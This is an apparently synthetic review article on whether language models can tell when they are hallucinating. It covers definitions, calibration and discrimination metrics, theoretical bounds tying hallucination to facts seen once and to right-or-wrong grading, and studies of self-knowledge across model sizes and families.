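# Do language models know when they are hallucinating? Self-knowledge across model families and sizes

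## Hallucination, self-knowledge and how they are measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns learned from an enormous amount of writing. It answers factual questions the same way, and its false answers are usually as fluent as its true ones. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Self-knowledge is how closely a model's reports of whether it knows an answer match whether it answers correctly. A model may know very little and still have excellent self-knowledge if it declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest. "Know" here means being able to produce the right answer and doesn't imply any experience.

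In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model evidently did not know the date, yet it never declined to answer. The disagreement between its answers is a sign of uncertainty, but no single reply showed any. Researchers who study self-knowledge ask how far models can turn such signs into an honest "I don't know", and why some do it much better than others.

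### What counts as a hallucination

Some researchers use "hallucination" for any factual error, others for a summary that contradicts its source document, and others for a slip in reasoning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

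Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a wrong answer is a hallucination only if it lacks an honest hedge. With a hedge, it is a hypothesis for the reader to check. This narrower definition matters for self-knowledge because a model can hallucinate less by hedging its wrong answers, without learning any new facts. Confusing uncertainty with hallucination also causes practical problems. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident false ones. Most experiments on self-knowledge avoid the harder cases by using short factual questions with one agreed answer, where a hallucination is a wrong answer given as fact.

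Even there, a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact and makes something up, or it may have the fact and still get the question wrong. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases in three small models by asking each question six times. They counted a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared every time, and they set aside the rest. When they changed the wording around the known questions, the models got between 4% and 24% of them wrong, depending on the model, the question set and how misleading the new wording was. Some errors occurred even with innocent prompts, as when Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, switched to the Arctic fox after the prompt asked for entirely factual and precise answers.

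Adding a line of text that urged accuracy corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on unknown ones. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were sorted, since a model that has answered a question wrong six times will probably get it wrong a seventh time. Still, the two kinds of error need different remedies.

Estimates of how much a model knows also depend on how thoroughly it is tested. Kim and colleagues reworded each question up to 30 times and counted a fact as accessible if any version drew out the right answer. Their labels stabilized after about ten rewordings, but they note that another rewording could always change a fact's label from inaccessible to accessible, and never the reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyzed 4 million responses from 13 models and reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts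 in its test and that many of their errors were failures of recall. Letting a model reason before answering recovered some of the facts it had otherwise failed to recall.

For this reason, most studies of self-knowledge compare a model's report with the answer it gives. If a model has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it, and so declines the question, its report counts as right by this standard. Admitting ignorance is the desired behaviour whether the model cannot retrieve the fact or never stored it, but a test that counts only right answers scores it zero, the same as a fabrication.

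### Where the probabilities come from

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("DEEPSEEK" becomes D, EEP, SEE and K in one system). It then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token. It either picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draws pick less likely tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before, so every answer has a probability regardless of its tone.

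Training sets those numbers in stages. Pretraining, or base training, shows the model a huge text collection and penalises it more the less probability it gave to the text that came next. This produces a base model, which can continue documents but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using examples of good replies, human judgements of which of two replies is better, or rewards for replies that pass some check. Reasoning training is a kind of post-training that teaches the model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a spelling question. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

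### Ways of asking

The most direct test is to ask a model whether it can answer a question before it answers. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Can you answer this question correctly?" and scores the answerability judgement as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the next word is "yes" or "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) asks for the judgement and the answer in separate conversations, so that the model cannot see its own answer and stand by it.

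An older variant trains the model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added a small output to their models and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know". The target was the fraction of the model's own sampled answers to a question that were right. They noted that such a predictor might instead learn how hard a question is for anyone, and this concern has grown into a dispute over whether these reports involve introspection at all.

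A second approach, verbal confidence, asks the model to state how sure it is along with its answer, as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a reasoning model writes its chain of thought, then its answer, then a confidence number, so the number can draw on both the reasoning and the answer. A judgement based only on the question can't use either, and this alone can make the two differ.

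Benchmarks more often give the model a chance to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) gives each model 6,000 difficult questions and instructs it to answer only if confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. This method resembles ordinary use more closely than a probability does, but as a measure of confidence it records only whether the model chose to answer each question, and the model has to decide how much confidence is enough.

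Researchers can also question a model after it answers. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with one of its own answers and read the probability that it assigned to "True", which they call P(True). The prompt doesn't identify the answer as the model's own, so the model evaluates it like any other claim, and the test is partly a test of fact-checking.

Finally, an experimenter can estimate a model's confidence without asking it, using either the probability of the answer's tokens or the agreement among repeated answers. The probability of a string measures how likely the model is to use that wording, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability although both are right. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by using lettered options, so that each answer was one token. Agreement across samples is less sensitive to wording if the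 experimenter groups answers with the same meaning, but it requires many runs, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

These unasked signals can show whether a model's words match its own behaviour, which correctness alone cannot. In the birthday example, the model stated each answer flatly even though its answers varied from one attempt to the next. Yona and colleagues call a match between the two faithful uncertainty. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models largely fail at it without special prompting or training.

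### Calibration and discrimination

Once each answer has a confidence score, two things can be good or bad about the scores. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers given at 70%, 70% should be right. Kalai and colleagues use the old comparison with a weather forecaster, on whose 70% days it should rain seven times in ten. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

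$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|acc(b) - conf(b)|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, its accuracy in that group is 70%, which is 20 points below its confidence. If it gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right, its accuracy equals its confidence. The error over all 100 answers is therefore $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

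Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

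A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly between its right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder case in real data when it compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and a signal from inside the network. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, although the comparison is rough because the errors came from somewhat different sets of questions. Yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed far more between its high-confidence and low-confidence groups. A third measure, the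 Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

There is some disagreement over whether calibration or discrimination matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that AUROC ignores the actual confidence values, so a model could inflate them all equally and keep the same AUROC. That is a fair objection for anyone who has to act on "90% sure". For self-knowledge, though, discrimination seems the better guide. Anyone with a batch of graded answers can rescale badly calibrated confidences without changing their order, but rescaling can't separate a right answer from a wrong one given the same confidence.

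Yona and colleagues put the typical AUROC on realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85 and use a simulation to show what such values mean in practice. In the simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it must also withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers lost is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at around 0.95.

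### Thresholds and the hallucination rate

A model that withholds answers needs an answering threshold, the confidence level above which it answers and below which it abstains. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns it p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Ordinary tests don't penalize wrong answers, so t is 0 and any guess that has a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

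Benchmark tables most often show the hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues define it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partially correct answers. The rate does not measure self-knowledge, although it appears to. An invented example shows why. Three models face the same 100 questions, and each could answer 40 correctly if it tried them all.

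| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Answered, of the 40 it could | Answered, of the 60 it could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40/60 = 67% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10/70 = 14% | 75% | 17% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 95 | 3/98 = 3% | 5% | 5% |

Model C has by far the lowest hallucination rate but no self-knowledge. It answers 5% of the questions it knows the answer to and 5% of those it doesn't, as it would if it chose which questions to answer at random.

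A and B are the more instructive pair because they could be the same model with different confidence thresholds. Suppose the model ranks the 100 questions by confidence and can answer 30 of the top 40, 10 of the next 40 and none of the last 20. It produces B's row if it answers only the top 40, and A's if it answers the top 80. The ranking is the same in both cases, with an AUROC of about 0.83, but raising the threshold from A's to B's lowers the hallucination rate from 67% to 14%. A large difference between two models' rates may therefore reflect caution, self-knowledge or both.

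Jackson and colleagues also report an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as a percentage of all questions. It gives A 0, B 20 and C −1, which is a more sensible order. They acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Filling in the last two columns of the table for a real model requires a second run in which it must answer every question, because the first run doesn't show which of its abstentions were wise.

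Those columns contain two opposite errors. Fu and colleagues call it an illusion when a model judges that it can answer but is wrong, and an omission when it judges that it can't answer but would have been right. A makes 40 illusions and no omissions, B makes 10 of each, and C makes 3 illusions and 38 omissions. Park and colleagues measure the same errors as the share of wrong answers among questions the model claims to know and the share of right answers among questions it claims not to know. For B, these are 10 in 40 and 10 in 60.

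Counting how often the claim matches the outcome would be a poor substitute. By that count A scores 60%, B 80% and C 59%, so C looks about as good as A, and a model that declined every question would also score 60%. Similarly, a model that gets 90% of questions right can reach 90% agreement by claiming to know every answer. Park and colleagues found a case close to this in Gemini 3 Flash, which answered yes to 96% of questions and had the highest agreement but the weakest discrimination of the three commercial models they tested.

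Their remedy is a measure from the psychology of perception, written d′ (type 2). It converts the share of "yes" among questions the model gets right and the share among those it gets wrong to positions on the normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. The result is 0 for C and about 1.6 for B. Park and colleagues regard 1 as moderate and 2.5 as close to the ceiling. The measure largely removes the effect of a general tendency to say yes or no. It is less effective at removing differences in ability, which is a problem when comparing models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues describe a ratio, meta-d′/d′, that divides a model's sensitivity to its own errors by its performance on the task itself. This ratio works best where answers come from a fixed set of options, and is hard to apply to free text.

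## Theory: why a usable signal should exist, and why models guess anyway

If someone's birthday wasn't in a model's training data, the model can only get it right by luck. Its probabilities may still show that the date is a guess, because pretraining pushes them towards reflecting the model's uncertainty. But pretraining doesn't train the model to state that uncertainty. Post-training could, but the usual scoring rewards a guess over an admission of not knowing, which helps explain why the model gives a date anyway.

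### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that good prediction can force a base model to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. In the paper's setting, every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, so they cannot be worked out from other facts. The paper's example is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

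The proof uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements and 200 of them occur only once. Then roughly 20% of further statements from the same source will be ones the training set lacked. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up equally often in real text. A model that only repeated its training statements would not be calibrated, because it would assign all its probability to them although they make up only 80% of new text. To account for the missing mass, a calibrated model has to spread about 20% of its probability over statements it has never seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of the 20% falls on falsehoods.

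With at least 99% probability over the choice of training set, the bound is:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge MF - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*MF* is the share of training statements that occur exactly once, *F* the number of true facts, *H* the number of plausible falsehoods and *n* the number of training documents. The bound also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026) describes a looser version, in which that likelihood can differ from the average by a limited factor, and notes that hallucination becomes unavoidable only when the missing mass exceeds the error terms.

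Those terms matter more than the paper's title suggests. For sandwiches, there are so many possible falsehoods that *F/H* is practically zero. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. That makes the bound very weak for birthdays, which have since become the standard example.

The argument doesn't apply to some facts. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, and the title of a book or article usually appears in many places. Kalai and Vempala conclude that inventing references isn't statistically inevitable, although models are notorious for it. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

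### Generating a statement is harder than judging one

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general bound that covers prompts and "I don't know". They compared generating statements with a yes-or-no task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are *E* possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. The result is:

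$$err \ge 2\,err_{iiv} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, *err*<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the is-it-valid test that the model gets wrong, and *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

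Both ways of failing the test lead to the factor of 2. If the model accepts a false statement as true, it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*. The test includes each error with probability 1/(2*E*), so the model generates that error at least twice as often as the test presents it. The model can also reject a true statement because its probability is too low. Suppose these rejected statements make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 20% of its probability below the cutoff. True statements below the cutoff can account for at most *V/E* of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

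For birthdays that never appeared in training, a model has no basis for telling valid from invalid. Applying the bound to a whole set of arbitrary facts gives:

$$err \ge sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this version, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by *N*. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus any miscalibration, δ. The term that is now about 0.005 was 0.82 in the earlier bound, which made that bound useless for birthdays.

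Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

A poor model can also fail the is-it-valid test on facts that appear many times in its training data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", since both end in "out of". It therefore chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, and more data would not help. The 2026 paper similarly attributes invented references to neural networks storing titles less reliably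 than a database would.

### A perfect signal behind a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues also proved that the bound is nearly tight by describing a calibrated model that makes hardly more errors than the minimum. Its design shows why a hallucinating model may still have a usable signal. The model always gives the right date for a person whose birthday was in the training data, and picks one of the 365 dates at random for anyone else.

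Known and guessed dates look the same in the text, but their probabilities separate them perfectly, because a known date gets all the probability that the model gives to dates and a guessed one gets 1/365 of it. Repeating the question would produce the same date each time for a known birthday and a mix of dates for an unknown one, much as DeepSeek-V3 produced three different birthdays for Kalai. Real models remember some facts only partly, so their probabilities should separate known from unknown less cleanly.

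This model also outputs "I don't know", but it does so about each person as often as the training text does. If writers say they don't know someone's birthday in 10% of the relevant text, the model will output "I don't know" 10% of the time, even if it has learned the date. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text therefore doesn't produce self-knowledge, because the model learns how often writers didn't know a fact rather than whether it has learned that fact itself.

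A model can escape the bound by abstaining at the right moments. The simplest example from Kalai and colleagues is a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached. It answers what it can look up or compute and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates. The inequality permits this because "I don't know" appears far more often in the system's output than in ordinary text, which makes δ large.

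In these theorems, "calibrated" means that a model's output matches the frequencies of text, not that its confidence matches how often it is right. The database fails the first standard but has perfect self-knowledge. The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* therefore does not rule out a model that is truthful and whose stated confidence is accurate, although the title seems to if "calibrated" is read in the second sense.

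Abstaining reduces coverage. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study a related problem, in which a model must learn a formal language from examples. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its examples will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

### Calibration over the meaning of answers

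That construction had a perfect signal by design. Real models get their probabilities from pretraining, which penalises false confidence. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. For an unknown birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates averages a penalty of ln 365, about 5.9. A model that puts 90% on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest over the others averages about 8.2, because the favoured date is almost always wrong.

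In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed this kind of reasoning into a theory of when base models are calibrated over the meaning of whole answers. To measure this calibration, they sampled many responses to each question and had another language model reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. The model's confidence is the fraction of responses that give its most common answer. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

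Suppose the most common answer is right only 60% of the time on those questions. Making that answer somewhat less likely there would lower the pretraining penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help. They then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, but earlier work proves only a weaker version.

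Whether the adjustment is easy depends on what the model can predict about itself. The model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely overall, it must change the probabilities for the first word of its response. To do that, it must estimate how often it would answer "Paris" before it has written anything, but it doesn't need to know the right answer. This step, too, has been proved only in a weaker form.

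If the mechanism is right, base models have something close to a judgement of whether a question is answerable before they begin to answer. This judgement would be implicit, and the theory gives no reason to expect that a model could put it into words.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. Chain of thought should break this calibration, because a model can't tell which answer it will reach until it has done the reasoning. Reward training should break it too, by replacing the objective that kept the probabilities calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, among others, on four datasets, asking for a single word, a full sentence or a chain of thought. The models had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). As predicted, only the base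 models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

This is a good result for a theory that could have failed in several places. But it supports the theory's predictions more than its mechanism, because a match between confidence and accuracy doesn't show whether a model estimates its own answers in advance. It also doesn't establish discrimination between right and wrong answers, since a model with the same confidence in every answer could still have confidence that matches its accuracy.

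### What the scoring rewards

Under right-or-wrong grading, even a poor guess scores better on average than saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

Their proposed penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer removes that advantage whenever confidence is below the threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has 3.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer then faces opposite incentives under the two rules:

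| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Expected score for guessing at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 |

An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and none for an error. Someone with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because guessing would earn only 0.6 points on average.

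Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks prominent on leaderboards or in developers' reports, including SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair response with factual errors (5 or 6).

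This scoring can explain why models guess only if it also influences how developers build them. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does, because developers consider such scores when choosing data, methods and finished models. That is plausible, but their 2026 experiment tests a narrower claim, that the scoring discourages a developer from adopting a remedy. They gave SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to four leading models of 2025. In the remedy, each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The paper reports the share of right answers, and that share minus the share of wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers can be calculated.

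| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

All four models lost accuracy, so the remedy would lower their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy. Their scores would rise if each error carried a one-point penalty. GPT-5's wrong answers fell by 30 points and its right answers by 7, so the disagreement between its answers was a usable signal that it hadn't acted on by default.

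Even without the consistency check, stating the scoring rule in the prompt raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46 under the one-point penalty. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn against treating the experiment as a controlled comparison between models. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary use, so a model still needs a sensible one of its own.

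### Guesses or hallucinations?

*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the incentive argument to object to the word "hallucination". A student who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico could write "John Smith", which the essay gives a 0.01% chance of being right. Hardly any students do, because the embarrassment outweighs the tiny chance of a mark. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, and over trillions of training tokens even very unlikely guesses are sometimes right. On this view, models guess by default, and they sometimes refrain because companies reduce the guessing in post-training.

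This account of invented birthdays seems right, except for the essay's claim that training doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The birthday calculation above shows that pretraining does penalize misplaced confidence. A base model that has learned to spread its probability over 365 dates assigns no date a high probability, and it outputs a single date only because the software draws one at random. The essay's claim better describes right-or-wrong grading after pretraining. The account also fits badly when a model has the right answer but gives another, as in Simhi and colleagues' polar bear example.

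The essay also claims that the model knows it is guessing. It cites a finding, without naming the research, that features related to deception become active inside a model while it hallucinates. Critics of the essay accept that recalling and inventing may differ internally, but deny that such a difference amounts to knowledge. Research on human memory supports them. Slotnick and Schacter reported in 2004 that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people endorse both equally, so a brain can carry a signal that its owner can't report. Some of these critics prefer the term "confabulation", which psychologists use for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive. Deception-related features might also be active for other reasons, since any elaborate behaviour draws on many general-purpose processes.

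The disagreement is partly about what "know" means, but part of it can be tested. If a model recognises its guesses, it should be able to withhold them when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The four models tested on SimpleQA only partly did this, which suggests that they have some access to their uncertainty, but less than the essay implies.

### What the theories predict about size and family

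The singleton bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters and holds for any learning algorithm. A larger base model trained on the same text should therefore invent one-off facts about as often as a smaller one, provided both are calibrated. More text may not help either, since Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items occurs exactly once however large the collection grows. Larger models should make fewer errors about well-documented facts, because they can store repeated facts that a small model can't, but errors about obscure facts should persist until post-training teaches the model to abstain. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy can't reach 100% at any size because some questions have no available answer.

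In these theories, a model doesn't need to be a minimum size to have self-knowledge. The database with a calculator has it perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues' account also gives no reason to expect small base models to be badly calibrated on short answers, though larger ones might more easily predict their own answers to harder questions. Neither theory predicts how discrimination changes with size. That depends on how many facts a model half remembers, and the birthday model assumes that a language model remembers each fact either perfectly or not at all.

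Base models from different families should behave similarly if they were trained on similar text. Their post-trained versions can diverge when developers reward abstention differently, which should most directly affect the answering threshold. Two small OpenAI models show that this effect can be large. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini's accuracy was only slightly higher. If the two models have about the same knowledge, GPT-5-mini must have abstained mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly, because abstaining at random would have reduced its right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

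## Size series: how self-knowledge changes inside one model family

The theories don't predict how discrimination changes as models grow, so researchers have to measure it. The simplest design compares several sizes from one family, whose members usually share a developer, an architecture and much of their training text. This comparison doesn't isolate size perfectly, because a larger model also stores more facts and so gets a different set of questions wrong.

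### The first gains with size

Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, story completion and Python programming. They first measured P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "True" when it judges one of its own answers.

With no worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50% and badly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. For a question about who was the third US president, the model might see James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson before judging "James Monroe".

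P(True) improved with size on almost every task. Answers that a model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. It could well have shrunk instead, because larger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

To train P(IK), the prediction of whether a model knows an answer, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model for each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major benefit.

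The largest model's P(IK) separated the trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. On other tasks, the result depended heavily on what the training had covered:

| Test task (52-billion-parameter model) | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
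| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly every question. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by assigning 50% to every question. Larger models generally transferred better, but what even the largest model learned was partly specific to trivia.

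The largest model's P(IK) partly reflected whether it could answer with the information in its prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although the P(IK) training had never included source documents.

A larger model might still score better on such tests only because it can better judge how hard questions are for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, identical in design but trained on different text. The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only the second model got right. The second model's P(IK) averaged 0.477 on its own 826 questions and 0.409 on the first model's 650. So P(IK) carried some information about what the particular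 model knew, but the gap was only 5 to 7 points. They ran this check at a single size, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement with size comes from better self-knowledge.

### Questions that nobody can answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied self-knowledge using questions that have no definite answer. They collected 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. Some call for a prediction, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, and others call for a preference, such as whether to travel into space or to the ocean floor. Their benchmark, SelfAware, combines these with 2,337 similar questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

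A program compared each reply with a list of sentences expressing uncertainty and flagged it as uncertain if the match was close enough. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that drew an uncertain reply with the share of uncertain replies that were to unanswerable questions. In the GPT-3 series and its instruction-tuned counterpart, InstructGPT, F1 rose with size under all three styles of prompt. But tuning could matter more than size. Vicuna-13B, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, beat the untuned LLaMA-65B. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, compared with an average of 84.93% for two human volunteers.

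SelfAware is a poor test of self-knowledge in the sense used here, because it treats every Wikipedia question as answerable whether or not the model can answer it. The smallest InstructGPT model got 2.48% of those questions right, the largest 10.61% and GPT-4 42.64%. If the smallest model had said it didn't know the answers to the other 97%, its score would have been lower. The rise in F1 therefore shows mainly that larger models are better at recognising the type of question SelfAware counts as unanswerable. A model that replied "I'm not sure" to everything would still get an F1 of 47%.

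Researchers still use SelfAware, sometimes with a weaker measure. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only how often a model declines the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

### From no answer to a wrong answer

A year after SelfAware, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) reported what looked like the opposite trend. The study covered 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. BLOOM, an open model series, ranged from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT series ranged from a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some were base models and others had gone through post-training, which the paper calls "shaping up".

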